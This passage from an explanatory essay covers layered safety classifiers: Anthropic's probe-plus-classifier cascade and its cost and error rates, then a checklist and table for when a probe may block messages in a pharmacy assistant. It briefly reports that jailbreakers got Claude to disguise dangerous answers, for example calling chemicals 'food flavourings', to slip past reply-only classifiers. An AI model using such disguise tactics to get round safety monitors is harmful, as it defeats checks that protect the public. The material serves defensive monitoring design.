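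An intermediate version used language models for both stages. The first stage used about a third as much compute per exchange as the second and passed on about 10% of the traffic. If the first stage uses 1 unit of compute per exchange, the second adds 0.1 × 3 = 0.3 on average, so the first accounts for about 77% of the total. Most of the remaining reduction in compute therefore had to come from the first stage, which in the final version is a linear probe on Claude's own activations. The second stage combines a probe with a separate classifier.

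The final system used 40 times less computation than having one language-model classifier check every exchange. Anthropic's *Next generation constitutional classifiers* reports that it added about 1% to computation. In a trial, the system flagged 0.05% of real traffic, compared with 0.38% for the previous generation. Even if every flag was a mistake, the false-alarm rate can't be much higher than 0.05%. In more than 1,700 hours of attempts, nobody found a single attack that extracted fully detailed answers to all eight target questions. Experts working outside the bounty programme had managed this against the intermediate version, with considerable effort and automated tools.

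Cunningham and colleagues also found that the classifier needs the request as well as the reply. Attackers had persuaded Claude to disguise its answers, for example by calling chemicals "food flavourings", and such a reply can look harmless alone. A classifier given both had 2 serious vulnerabilities in 226,000 attack queries, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the older system, which classified requests and replies separately. These counts are small enough that, at the older system's rate, 226,000 queries would reveal two or fewer vulnerabilities about one time in five.

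Anthropic's cascade is strong evidence that a linear boundary can select which cases a better judge should examine. But the cascade enforces a rule about a few dangerous subjects, and its results don't cover exceptions that depend on a record.

### An acceptance checklist

The pharmacy can decide what a region may do by asking five questions about each rule.

1. Do people who know the rule agree on the verdicts? If not, a person should decide.
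2. Can a program check the condition with a database lookup or arithmetic? If so, the pharmacy doesn't need a region for it.
3. Does the region pass the negation pairs and the rewording test at its working threshold, on text that its designer didn't write? If not, it shouldn't block anything by itself.
4. How many of its blocks would be wrong, given how rare violations are?
5. How much harm does each kind of mistake cause, and can the customer easily undo it?

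The fourth question is the easiest to overlook. Suppose the pharmacy wants nine out of ten blocks to be right and the region catches 90% of violations. If one message in ten breaks the rule, a false-alarm rate of 1% is low enough. If only one in a thousand breaks it, the rate has to be about 0.01%, and establishing that with 95% confidence takes about 30,000 harmless test messages with no false alarms. The probes that flagged 29% or more of harmless but alarming prompts are far from meeting that standard.

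| What the region may do | When | Pharmacy examples |
|---|---|---|
| Decide alone | The rule concerns a topic, the region passes every test, and mistakes are cheap and easy to undo | Redirecting questions that have nothing to do with the pharmacy |
| Flag for a slower judge | The topic narrows the search, but wording, purpose or an exception settles the verdict | Requests for a dose; bulk orders that may be for resale |
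| Not judge | The verdict depends on a record, a calculation or professional judgement | Whether a pharmacist has confirmed; "Two to four tablets are allowed"; whether waiting would be dangerous |

For the main pharmacy rule, the region would flag possible dose requests at a low threshold. A guard that reads the policy would then decide whether each flagged message asks for a dose, and code would check the database for the pharmacist's confirmation. If the guard is right, it clears the negated request, the translation and the remark about liquorice, and passes on the plain violation and its rewording. The code finds no confirmation for those two, so the assistant refuses. The exception message gets an answer only if the confirmation is on record, whatever the customer has typed. The region will miss some violations, so the assistant's own instructions should also contain the rule.
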